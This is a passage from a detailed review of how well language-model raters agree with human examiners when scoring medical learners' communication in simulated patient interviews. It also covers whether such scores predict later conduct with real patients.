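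That test needs the same people to rate every conversation, as the third-party raters did but the 13 SPs did not. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each conversation, replaces one with the model's rating, and checks whether agreement is meaningfully worse in the mixed panel than in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough, and the trial has roughly that many, but they include pairs of conversations from the same person, which provide less information than conversations from 100 separate people would.

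A model can also do well overall but poorly on the conversations that are hardest to judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore compares the model with people separately on items where the human raters agreed and items where they did not. The learners whose conversations raters disagree on are often the ones for whom a school most needs a dependable score.

The most valuable new data would be human ratings of conversations with the AI patients. The 118 transcripts already exist, and the University of Rochester's *SOPHIE 2.0* information sheet told participants that the team might release anonymized versions. A rater would need about 20 hours to read or listen to all 118, at up to ten minutes each, plus time to fill in the forms. Four raters, including some clinicians from outside Rochester, would give a reference of known reliability and show whether the model also agrees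 with raters not trained by the original raters' program. The new raters should not know which conversation came first.

A precise estimate would need a larger sample. With one conversation from each of 51 people, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.86. With 200 people, the interval would narrow to about 0.69 to 0.81. The team had planned for up to 200 participants.

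To measure learning, the researchers would need to assign the cases in a balanced order instead of letting participants choose, and to randomly assign half of the participants to hold both conversations without feedback. If both halves improved equally, the gain would reflect repetition or familiarity with the form. The same model version should score every conversation, because even a small change in scoring severity between the first and second rounds would look like learning.

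## Where automated ratings depart from human ones

SOPHIE's automated rater agreed with human raters about as well as one ordinary human rater did, but this was shown only on three cancer cases and with raters from a single communication program. Other teams have compared automated and human ratings of history-taking interviews, counseling, bad-news conversations and ordinary exchanges of emotional support. Their results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none. Differences between models account for part of that range, but the kind of item being rated and the quality of the human ratings seem to matter at least as much.

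### Acts a rater can find and qualities it has to judge

Automated and human ratings agree most on items that a rater can settle by finding one passage in the conversation. Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment*, used 2,027 recorded OSCE encounters from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. Software transcribed the recordings, and several language models rated one item on the communication form, whether the student summarized the patient's medical history. In the examinations from 2021 and 2022, GPT-4 gave the same mark as the trained human graders about 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88.

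The same model reached a kappa of only 0.42 on the 2019 examinations and 0.56 on those from 2020. Pass rates do not fully explain these low values. Kappa falls when nearly everyone passes, and graders gave full credit to 89% of students in 2019, compared with about 70% in each later year. But at 95% agreement, the 2019 pass rate would lower kappa only to about 0.75, and the 2020 students passed at the same rate as the 2021 students. The four best models all gave the same mark to between 85% and 88% of the recordings in every year, so the transcripts had probably not become easier to score. Shakur and colleagues conclude that the human grading most likely changed. The model's kappa doubled between 2019 and 2022, but its own marking may have stayed the same.

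Agreement is also high on checklists of many such items. In one study from Zhang and colleagues' review, GPT-4 checked 106 conversations for 45 categories of medical history and reached a kappa of 0.83 against a human rater, though kappa was below 0.6 for several rare or overlapping categories. In another, with 31 Chinese students and three cases, automated and human checklist totals had ICCs of 0.92 to 0.98. *Development and Prospective Validation of CPX-MATE* (2026) describes a South Korean system that scored 60 senior students on a 45-item checklist during an emergency medicine rotation. Its agreement was 0.916 both with a professor who watched live and with a resident who watched the video.

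The South Korean figure of 0.916 is Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa. For a yes/no item, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" marks. The two raters in the earlier example agreed on 90% of learners but had a kappa of only 0.44. Their chance agreement under AC1 is 0.18, so their AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.88. An AC1 of 0.916 is good agreement, but it isn't comparable with GPT-4's kappa of 0.88.

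Agreement drops when raters have to score a whole interview on a scale. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro score transcripts of ten recorded encounters on the Master Interview Rating Scale (MIRS). Its 28 items cover questioning, organization, empathy and similar skills, each scored from 1 to 5. The human ratings were 174 consensus scores from the medical educators who had written the cases. Depending on the model and prompt, the automated scores matched the educators' scores exactly 27 to 44% of the time and came within one point 67 to 87% of the time. The two scores fell on the same side of a pass mark of 3 in 75 to 88% of comparisons.

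Agreement within one point and pass-fail accuracy are lenient measures, so they need a benchmark. If human scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a rater who gave everyone a 3 would come within one point 60% of the time. If 80% of the human scores were 3 or higher, a rater who passed everyone would be right on 80% of pass-fail decisions but miss every student who needed help. Geathers and colleagues conclude that the models agree well with people in identifying students who need support, but overall pass-fail accuracy can't establish that. A school would need to know what share of the low scorers the model identified.

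Better prompts appeared to raise exact agreement to 52%, but the team got that figure by picking the best of four prompting methods for each item on the same ten encounters it used for testing. It calls the result a theoretical upper bound. With about six human scores per item, the bound is very loose. If four methods were each right 40% of the time and made independent errors, choosing the best on six scores would make accuracy look like about 60%. MedSimAI, which used GPT-4o and the MIRS, was tested on more data, 104 transcripts. Its scores matched the human ones exactly 32.5% of the time, came within one point 64.1% of the time, and led to the same pass-fail decision in 87.0% of cases.

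Whether an item concerns facts or feelings doesn't fully predict how well a model rates it. In the ten encounters, all four models did well at judging whether the student clarified and verified information or used encouragement, but badly at judging whether the student acknowledged the effect of the illness, reached a shared plan or minimized jargon. Rating the jargon item means judging the absence of jargon over a whole conversation, and whether a word is jargon depends on the listener. SOPHIE's rater was also weakest on Be Explicit, the skill that covers jargon and clear language.

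### When language models judge empathy reliably

Human experts struggle with many of the same items. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and the other offered support. Three communication experts, three language models and a group of online workers each rated the conversations on 21 items from four published frameworks. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026).

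Across the 21 items, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the online workers and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the workers, but its results table supports 0.33.) The model tended to agree more with the experts on items where the experts agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67. For the online workers, that correlation was only 0.17.

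| Item | Two experts | Experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experts and online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the other person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Turning the talk to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

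The model looks better than an expert on several rows, partly because its ratings are compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which contains less random error than any one expert's. If kappa is treated as a reliability, the experts' kappa of 0.58 on a typical item gives the three together a reliability of about 0.81, and a fourth expert would be expected to agree with them at √(0.58 × 0.81), or about 0.68. The model's 0.60 is slightly worse than the agreement expected of a fourth expert. On validating emotions, the model's 0.63 is better than the expected figure of about 0.51.

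The exception is dismissing emotions, where the model's agreement with the experts was 0.17, compared with about 0.60 expected of a fourth expert. Its errors are therefore concentrated where a school would least want them, because an empathy test should catch a clinician who brushes aside a patient's fear. The estimate comes from only 50 conversations, and dismissals may have been rare among them.

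Kumar and colleagues call language models reliable in the settings where experts are reliable. All 200 conversations were short written exchanges between strangers, and none involved clinicians. The experts also had little or no training on the rating forms, so trained experts might agree more closely with one another and set a higher standard for the models.

### Severity in both directions

An automated rater can rank learners sensibly and still mark everyone too high or too low. Early reports were mostly of inflated scores. In a study of bad-news conversations that Zhang and colleagues include, ChatGPT gave 12 second-year students average scores of 27.9 and 24.1 out of 30 under two prompts, one with the scoring form and one without, while faculty members gave them an average of 16.8. In another study they include, GPT-4o's scores for neurology cases were about 12 percentage points higher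 than those of four experts. Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison on video-recorded injections, in which AI models gave an average score of 28.2 and people gave 25.3.

More recent models have erred in the other direction. Hirosawa (2026), in *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, had GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro score 40 Japanese transcripts from 20 first- and second-year residents. Each resident interviewed one patient with abdominal pain and one with chest pain, and presented an assessment and plan. Half of the interviews were with a person and half with a chatbot. Two educators scored the same transcripts and settled their differences by discussion.

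The form rated six areas from 1 to 6. The educators' consensus ratings averaged 5.18, compared with 4.09 for Gemini and 3.68 for GPT-5.2. A 5 for communication means that the resident can work without direct supervision and a 4 means that the resident still needs it, so the gap would matter in practice. The ICC for absolute agreement with the educators was 0.22 for Gemini and 0.04 for GPT-5.2.

Severity explains only part of those low figures. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the educators' scores, and when the educators placed one transcript above another, Gemini did the same 69% of the time. Adding about a point to its scores would therefore make them usable for rough comparisons. GPT-5.2 put pairs in the educators' order only 49% of the time, no better than chance. It also hardly distinguished between residents. Judging from the published confidence intervals, its averages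 for the 20 residents had a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.41 for the educators' averages.

The educators' ratings were also a weak standard. Before they discussed their scores, their ICC was 0.14 and they never gave the same overall score. One scored an average of 1.12 points higher than the other, about as much as Gemini differed from their consensus (1.09). Hirosawa therefore treats the consensus as a practical reference and warns that poor agreement may reflect unstable human ratings as well as the models' behavior.

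Two further studies made the same kind of comparison. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), Jung, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini score the clinical reasoning of 21 German students, each of whom interviewed four fictional patients. In *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (2026), Takahashi used GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro to score seven people, from medical students to attending physicians, who each spoke with one virtual patient. In the table, "Chiu" is the bad-news study.

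| Study | Automated rater | Learners | Human average | Automated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 12 | 16.8 of 30 | 24.1 and 27.9 |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 3.19 of 5 | about 3.5 to 3.9 |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4o | 21 | 3.19 of 5 | about 3.3 to 3.4 |
| Takahashi | GPT-o1 Pro | 7 | 53.7 of 125 | 52.1 |
| Takahashi | GPT-5 Pro | 7 | 53.7 of 125 | 53.2 |
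| Hirosawa | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 20 | 5.18 of 6 | 4.09 |
| Hirosawa | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 20 | 5.18 of 6 | 3.68 |

Newer models in the table inflate scores less, but the human standards differ as much as the models do. The educators' scores in Hirosawa's study averaged more than 5 out of 6, perhaps because the educators judged whether a resident was safe to work under supervision, while the models may have scored for textbook completeness. In an earlier study by the same group, GPT-4's scores were close to the educators' for communication and history taking but too high for physical examination and reasoning. In the neurology study, subtracting 10 points from every automated score improved agreement with the experts, but a fixed correction works only while the model, the prompt and the experts all stay the same.

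### High repeatability mistaken for accuracy

A language model usually gives a transcript nearly the same score each time. Geathers and colleagues had GPT-4o score every encounter five times, and the runs agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement statistic with a maximum of 1, was 0.98). But scores from the same prompting method exactly matched the educators' scores less than half the time.

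In Takahashi's study, GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro each scored seven transcripts five times on 25 MIRS items, for a maximum of 125 points, and five physicians scored each transcript once. The repeatability ICC was 0.77 for GPT-o1 Pro and 0.82 for GPT-5 Pro, and the ICC among the physicians was 0.38. The models' ICCs compare each model with itself, while the physicians' ICC compares five different people, so they don't support Takahashi's description of the automated scores as more reliable. A fair comparison would have one physician score the same transcript five times without remembering the earlier scores.

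The study's strongest agreement figure, a correlation of 0.90 between GPT-o1 Pro and the physicians, has a similar problem. It was calculated across the 25 items rather than across the learners, so it shows that the model and the physicians agreed on which parts of the interview learners in general did well or badly. A school wants to know whether they would rank the same learners highest, which can be determined from the seven learners' average scores that Takahashi publishes.

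| Comparison | Correlation over 25 items | Correlation over 7 learners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 Pro and physicians | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 Pro and physicians | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The two models look interchangeable when their scores are compared by item, but not by learner. GPT-5 Pro gave one attending physician an average of 49.2, compared with 58.0 from GPT-o1 Pro and 56.4 from the physician raters. It gave the other 67.8, compared with 55.6 and 58.8. The physician raters scored the two attendings almost equally, while GPT-5 Pro put them nearly 19 points apart. Its five scores for the first attending had a standard deviation of only 2.6, so it consistently scored that attending low. One possible cause is that GPT-5 Pro scored the learners in two batches, which may have led it to exaggerate differences between people in the same batch.

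The correlation of 0.92 comes from only seven learners, too few for a firm conclusion, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.99. It is also higher than expected, because the five physicians' combined reliability of 0.75 limits an independent rater's average correlation with their combined ratings to about 0.87.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. In Jung and colleagues' study, four versions of GPT-4o-mini with different settings agreed with each other at ICCs of 0.60 to 0.81, but with the human raters at less than 0.20. On one item, whether the student's questions pointed to specific causes of the symptoms, the automated raters agreed closely with each other but poorly with people, probably because they interpreted the item differently from people. Checking only whether the models agreed with each other would have missed both problems.

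Some models also grade inconsistently when they rate the same conversation twice. Schiött, Ivegren and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to Grade Clinical Reasoning for Medical Students*, had seven models grade 30 conversations twice. The share of questions on which a model changed its answer ranged from 10% (o3-mini) to 23% (GPT-4o-mini). Low repeatability is a good reason to reject a rater, but a rater with high repeatability still needs other checks.

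### How the model, prompt and settings change the score

Model size made the largest difference in Jung and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o agreed with the two human raters at ICCs of 0.41 to 0.57, similar to the raters' agreement with each other (0.45). The experiment also varied temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, and whether the prompt told the model to act as an expert. For GPT-4o-mini, a higher temperature raised scores by 0.26 points on the five-point scale, and the expert prompt raised them by 0.27, moving them further from the human experts' ratings. Neither made much difference for GPT-4o.

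Schiött and colleagues found a similar order among models. Swedish medical students interviewed a robot that played patients with rheumatic diseases, and the graders answered 701 questions about what each student had asked, with "yes", "no", "partially" or "not applicable". Four rheumatologists each graded half of the 30 conversations, so that two graded each conversation independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, reached a kappa of 0.68 against the rheumatologists' final grades, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini.

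The rheumatologists averaged 0.71, with individual values from 0.59 to 0.80. This comparison favors the rheumatologists because their grades helped determine the final ones. Before any discussion, two rheumatologists gave the same answer to only 65% of the questions. The model's result is therefore impressive, and the model takes less than 30 seconds on a task that takes a physician about six minutes.

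Elaborate prompts often fail to help. Geathers and colleagues tried asking the models to list evidence first, showing them scored examples, and having them extract relevant passages before scoring. None of these methods gave better results than a plain prompt, and they often gave worse ones. Examples led the models to focus on particular wording, and the extraction step missed relevant parts of the conversation. Shakur and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. When software first retrieved the five most relevant passages and GPT-4 scored only those, kappa fell from 0.88 to 0.56, even though the retrieved passages contained the student's summary in 92% of a separate set of transcripts.

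Using several models is more useful when a person reviews the transcripts they disagree on. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o all gave the same mark for about 86% of the Texas encounters, and that mark matched the human one 98% of the time. The models agreed less often when the student got no credit (77%) than when the student got credit (89%), so people would have to review a larger share of the encounters that got no credit.

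### What a transcript leaves out

All these automated raters work mainly from text, and human raters often do too. Hirosawa's educators saw only anonymized transcripts, and Takahashi's physicians also rated transcripts. When neither rater can hear the learner, their agreement can't show what the transcript leaves out. The Texas and South Korean comparisons are stricter because the human raters watched the encounters, but their checklists mostly cover what the student said or did.

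Geathers and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro score two MIRS items, the pace of the interview and nonverbal skills, from video because these items can't be scored from a transcript. Its scores disagreed systematically with the educators' (alpha −0.47). The test had at most 20 scores, and the cameras often showed only one speaker at a time, so the model could not see how a student reacted to the patient. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and the result is weak evidence of what current models can do with a well-placed camera.

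Analyzing sound may be more promising. Zhang and colleagues' review includes a Taiwanese study in which 80 nursing students practiced obstetric conversations in virtual reality. Software scored five aspects of empathy, each from 0 to 2, using both the words and features of the voice. The ICC between its scores and the educators' average was 0.81, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 between educators. Researchers would have to score the same conversations from the words alone to find out how much the voice features contributed.

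The South Korean system starts from audio, but its language model, GPT-5, receives only a transcript. Transcription can also add words, and Shakur and colleagues note that their software, OpenAI's Whisper, sometimes invents them during silence. This did little harm when the question was whether a student had summarized the history. In a bad-news conversation, however, a long pause after the diagnosis may be the most skillful thing the learner does, and if the transcript fills it with invented speech, the learner could be penalized for a pause that deserved credit. If the transcript has timestamps, a school could check for words where the recording is silent.

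### Accent, language and ways of showing care

A rater that is accurate on average can still be wrong more often about some groups of learners. The most obvious cause is speech recognition that makes more errors for those groups. If the software garbles the sentence in which a learner asks permission to discuss the prognosis, a rater may score the corresponding item on the 3E form 1 instead of 4, which lowers the Empower score by 0.075. Strong language models can often work out a misspelled medical term from its context, as Shakur and colleagues found, but they can't recover a sentence that is missing from the transcript.

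Excluding conversations can make automated ratings look more accurate than they would be in use. The Texas team discarded 2% of its transcripts because of poor audio. In Schiött and colleagues' study, students spoke to the robot in English, which was no student's first language. The team classed 49 of 154 conversations as unusable and another 26 as acceptable with deviations, for reasons that included students leaving their role, off-topic talk and transcription errors. The 30 test conversations came from the remaining 79, so the kappa of 0.68 applies only to the cleaner half of the recorded conversations. If transcription errors were more common among students with stronger accents, those students had less influence on the published accuracy and would face more errors in use.

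None of these studies set out to compare accuracy between learners with different accents. A direct test would have a model score each conversation twice, once from the automatic transcript and once from a human-corrected version. The difference between the two scores would isolate the effect of recognition errors, and researchers could compare it across accent groups. If these differences had a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, 30 learners in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.04 between the groups.

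Cultural differences in expressing empathy are harder to test. Takahashi warns that a text-based form may miss indirect communication and culturally specific ways of showing respect or disagreement. Geathers and colleagues warn that models may favor the communication patterns that dominate their training data. The rating frameworks may also favor some patterns over others. The framework behind the six items in the table above counts advice and talk about oneself as faults, but a patient whose family usually shows sympathy by giving advice may not see advice as a fault.

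The low scores the models gave in Hirosawa's study probably came mostly from how they judged clinical plans, rather than from misreading Japanese, which depends heavily on context, honorifics and indirect expression. If misread politeness were the main cause, the models' scores should have fallen furthest below the educators' in patient care and communication. GPT-5.2's gap was smallest there (1.17 points) and largest in management (2.27), while Gemini's was 0.82 for communication and 1.62 for management. This is only a partial check, because the study had no English transcripts for comparison. The ICCs for communication were also only 0.08 and 0.24, against 0.13 between the two educators.

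There is evidence that examiners' marks vary with learners' gender and possibly ethnicity, so human ratings are not a neutral standard. A model that agreed with a biased panel would reproduce the panel's bias. Takahashi therefore calls for regularly comparing scores by sex, accent and communication style, and setting rules in advance on when to pause automated scoring if gaps appear.

### Stock phrases and playing to the score

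Learners who know that software will score them may learn which phrases earn credit, such as "I can only imagine how hard this must be," which is easy to memorize and fits almost any conversation. Shakur and colleagues warn that automated grading may change how students prepare. In their error analysis, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral often mistakenly counted any discussion of the patient's history as a summary, and stronger models sometimes counted a recap of symptoms that was part of explaining the diagnosis.

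Kumar and colleagues provide the best evidence on which raters are more easily fooled, although nobody in their conversations was trying to fool a rater. Online workers gave higher scores than experts on 18 of 21 items. In one conversation, a supporter replied that "we all wish things were different", which the experts marked as dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as everyone's. Individual workers variously read it as validating, showing understanding or encouraging the person to say more. In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one worker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in that way. An hour of training did not bring workers up to the experts' level on a different set of conversations.

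Untrained people therefore seem to be the most generous raters and trained experts the strictest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the experts on most items but was weak at spotting dismissal, so it might give most of the credit to a learner who says something warm and then brushes the patient's worry aside.

The workers' generous ratings may not be entirely wrong. On six of the nine items that support seekers also rated, the workers agreed with the seekers more closely than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that both workers and seekers simply rated too kindly. But ordinary phrases may actually comfort people, in which case experts who mark them down are measuring technique more than the effect on the person.

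The same research group's training study, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, also complicates the idea of gaming. People who practiced with personalized automated feedback shifted more toward the patterns the software scored than people who watched training videos or had no training. They may have been learning how to score well, but participants also reliably recognized replies that followed these patterns as more expressive of empathy. The study also found that people often feel empathy but fail to put it into words, so a learned phrase may express something they really feel.

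The incentive is stronger when the learner practices against the rater itself, as Schmidgall and colleagues' trained interviewer did. Students adapt more slowly than software, but they also have good reason to adapt. In typed encounters, they could also have another chatbot write their replies, so Zhang and colleagues recommend secure testing environments and identity checks for examinations.

A team could measure how much stock phrases affect a model's scores without involving any learners. It would insert three generic expressions of sympathy into each of 50 existing transcripts, at points where they add nothing, and have the model and several trained people score both versions without being told which is which. If the insertions raised the model's ratings by one point each on the 3E form's general-empathy and empathetic-language statements and by two points on the overall Empathize rating,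 its Empathize score would rise by 4/30, or 0.13, on the preprint's scales. If the human scores rose by only 0.03, stock phrases would affect the model's scores more than the human ones. A second version of the test could replace specific responses to the patient's worry with generic ones, which should lead a good rater to lower the score.

### Agreement by kind of skill

The table uses each study's own statistic, so only figures within a row are directly comparable.

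| Kind of skill | Automated rater and amount of data | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing the history | GPT-4, 1,120 encounters (Shakur and colleagues) | kappa 0.88 | |
| Checklist of questions asked | o3-mini, 30 conversations (Schiött and colleagues) | kappa 0.68 | kappa 0.71 with final grades |
| Clinical reasoning in an interview | GPT-4o, 21 students (Jung and colleagues) | ICC 0.41 to 0.57 | ICC 0.45 |
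| Interview skills on a 1 to 5 scale | Four models, 10 encounters (Geathers and colleagues) | 27 to 44% exact | |
| Inviting the person to say more | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 conversations (Kumar and colleagues) | kappa 0.86 | kappa 0.69 |
| Validating emotions | Same | kappa 0.63 | kappa 0.39 |
| Noticing dismissal of emotions | Same | kappa 0.17 | kappa 0.49 |
| Communication in Japanese interviews | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 40 transcripts (Hirosawa) | ICC 0.08 and 0.24 | ICC 0.13 |
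| Pace and nonverbal skills, from video | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 10 encounters (Geathers and colleagues) | alpha −0.47 | |

None of these tests used the models that were current in late 2026. The newest were GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which Hirosawa ran on January 9, 2026, and the somewhat later GPT-5.4, which SOPHIE's rater used. Current models probably find specific statements in a transcript more accurately, since that ability improved sharply from GPT-3.5 (kappa 0.35 on the Texas recordings) to GPT-4. Severity has not improved as steadily. The models' ratings were far too lenient in the 2025 bad-news study but far stricter than the educators' in January 2026, so a school that adopts a newer model has to measure its severity again.

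## Testing whether scores carry over to other patients

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only how a learner did in one simulated conversation. A school also wants to know whether learners who score well talk well with real patients. Researchers can look for evidence of this by comparing test scores with patient complaints, real patients' ratings, or the same learners' scores in other simulated encounters. Most of this evidence comes from tests with human actors.

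### Licensing scores and later complaints

Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 physicians who took Canada's national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practiced in Ontario or Quebec. The examination had 20 cases, but physician examiners scored communication in only three or four of them, such as one in which a terminally ill patient refused treatment. Examiners gave low marks for condescending or judgmental behavior and for ignoring the patient's responses. The team counted the written complaints against these physicians that provincial regulators investigated and upheld during the physicians' first 2 to 12 years of practice.

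| Communication score | Physicians | Upheld complaints | Complaints per 100 physicians per year | Relative rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 853 | 236 | 4.26 | 1.52 |
| Second quarter | 847 | 159 | 2.92 | 1.13 |
| Third quarter | 867 | 152 | 2.68 | 1.06 |
| Highest quarter | 857 | 149 | 2.51 | 1 (reference) |

The adjustment covers sex, specialty, province and country of training. Over the whole range of scores, a score two standard deviations lower was associated with 38% more complaints (95% confidence interval, 18 to 61%). The true link between skill and complaints is probably stronger, because scores from so few cases had an average reliability of only 0.41. Dividing the logarithm of 1.38 by √0.41 roughly corrects for this and gives a relative rate of about 1.65 for a two-standard-deviation difference in the underlying skill.

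General ability in the examination does not explain the link between communication scores and complaints, because the scores for taking a history and examining the patient, and for solving clinical problems, had no relationship to complaints. Communication scores also added to the prediction from the written test of clinical decisions, though that test alone predicted complaints at least as well as they did (a relative rate of 1.51 for two standard deviations). The researchers did not know which language each physician spoke best, so they could not rule out that less fluent physicians received both lower scores and more complaints without being less skilled at dealing with patients.

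The score is much weaker at predicting whether an individual physician will receive complaints. The 853 physicians in the lowest quarter received 236 complaints, so at least 72% of them had none. The other three quarters accounted for 460 of the 696 complaints. A licensing body that barred everyone in the lowest quarter would have excluded several hundred physicians who had no complaints and prevented only about a third of the total.

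*Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 9,340 American physicians. Those whose professionalism and communication ratings fell below the graduation target in their last year of training were more likely to receive patient complaints in their first year of practice. The ratings came from training programs, not from an examination with actors, so they support the general idea that communication problems show up early but do not validate any simulated test.

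None of the 21 studies of virtual patients in Zhang and colleagues' review compared scores with conduct toward real patients. A single school would struggle to make this comparison using complaints, because detecting a link as strong as the Canadian one with 80% power takes about 300 upheld complaints. At the Canadian rate of upheld complaints, that means following about 2,000 physicians for five years.

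### Unannounced actors and real patients

Complaints come only from the most dissatisfied patients, whereas actors who visit clinics unannounced can rate ordinary consultations. The clinician does not know which patient is the actor.

Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007), in *Ratings of Physician Communication by Real and Standardized Patients*, recruited 100 primary care physicians around Rochester, New York, who agreed to see two standardized patients within a year. One actor portrayed typical heartburn, and the other portrayed vague chest pain, several unexplained symptoms and moderate distress. After the visit, each actor rated the physician on five statements about support for the patient's autonomy, such as whether the physician offered options and encouraged questions. About 49 real patients per physician rated the same five statements in the waiting room.

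On a scale from 5 to 25, the actors gave an average of 17.2 and the patients 22.0. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30. If a school divided these physicians into a better and a worse half by the actors' ratings, the patients' ratings would put about 60% of them in the same half, compared with 50% by chance. Random error explains part of the mismatch, since the reliability was 0.57 for two actors and 0.78 for 49 patients. The researchers calculated that the correlation would be 0.47 if both measures were perfectly reliable, so most of the variation in one set of scores would still be unrelated to the other.

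The actors and patients may also have been judging different things. More than half of the patients had known their physician for over five years, and people who dislike a doctor often leave, whereas the actor was a stranger with a new problem. The patients filled in the questionnaire before their visit and the actors afterward, but this probably matters little. Patients of 57 of the physicians filled in a second questionnaire after their visits, and its scores correlated with the actors' at only 0.26.

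Fiscella and colleagues argue that the actors' ratings have better statistical properties. A physician would need ratings from 14 actors or 120 patients to reach a reliability of 0.90. But the actors' ratings could be more reliable without being right, because actors with the same training could agree on an impression that patients do not share. The physicians did not take an announced test, so the study cannot show how much people change their behavior when they know they are being scored. Fiscella and colleagues cite a Canadian study with a similar design in which the corrected correlation was 0.51, but it included only 26 residents.

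Real patients' ratings were also a noisy standard in *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication*, which analyzes questionnaires from 252 patients of 32 family physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for only 8% of the variation in ratings of effective and open communication. With eight patients per physician, about the average in that study, the average rating would have a reliability of 0.41. Suppose a ten-case test has a reliability of 0.71 and a true correlation of 0.50 with patients' experience. A study would then observe a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.71 × 0.41), or 0.27. A weak observed correlation is therefore compatible with a moderate true one, and researchers need many more patients per clinician to distinguish a weak true correlation from a moderate one.

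Patients also tend to rate generously. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, compared English patients' ratings of their consultations with trained raters' scores of the recordings. Patients agreed with the raters about good consultations, but they rated the consultations that the raters judged poor anywhere from poor to very good. Some patients may hesitate to criticize their doctor, and others may have wanted something that the raters' form does not cover.

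### Self-reported, observed and perceived empathy

Self-reported empathy correlates only weakly with observed empathy. Daniel Chen and colleagues (2010) tested one class of American medical students at the end of their second and third years. The students completed the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, and examiners scored their empathic behavior in an OSCE. The correlation was 0.22, which means the two measures shared about 5% of their variation. Over the year, the average self-reported score fell from 118.6 to 116.1 out of 140, while the average observed score rose from 3.96 to 4.15. A school that tracked only one measure could conclude that training reduced empathy or improved it, depending on which measure it used.

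The averages may have moved in opposite directions because students learn what to say to a patient while becoming less idealistic about the importance of empathy, which is the main subject of the Jefferson scale. Unreliability cannot explain this difference in direction.

Observers and actors can also disagree about the same encounter. In *Using Virtual Patients to Teach Empathy*, Foster, Chaudhary and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 70 first-year students to practice with one of three versions of a virtual patient with depression. One version gave immediate feedback on the student's empathy, another had a backstory that simulated following the patient through her life, and the control had neither. Each student then interviewed a human actor who gave them openings to respond with empathy.

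Trained assessors scored the students' replies to these openings with the Empathic Communication Coding System, which runs from 0 to 6. The backstory group averaged 2.20 and the control group 2.27, so the backstory showed no benefit on this measure. The actors, however, rated the backstory group significantly higher on warmth, rapport and empathic statements. The assessors worked from transcripts, so the actors may have responded to tone or facial expressions that the assessors could not observe. An automated rater that sees only a transcript might miss the same difference.

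### The same learners with a virtual and a human patient

The most direct way to test a virtual patient's scores is to have the same learners talk with both the virtual patient and human actors. If the scores measure a lasting skill, learners who do well with one should tend to do well with the other.

The largest comparison in Zhang and colleagues' review is a randomized crossover by Oliven and colleagues (2011) in Israel. Between 2008 and 2010, 262 medical students took both a conventional OSCE with human patients and a web-based version in which they typed questions to a virtual patient. The crossover design balanced the order of the examinations so that practice in one would not always favor the other. The two scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.71. Cronbach's alpha was 0.82 to 0.89 for the virtual examination and 0.65 to 0.74 for the human one, and correcting for this unreliability gives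 a correlation of about 0.84 to 0.97.

This correlation is not strong evidence about communication, because the score was the percentage of required items that the student covered when taking a history, examining the patient and ordering tests. A student who knows which questions to ask about chest pain can ask them of a person or a program, so medical knowledge alone could produce most of the correlation. The virtual patient also matched keywords, which gave the student little reason to phrase a question kindly.

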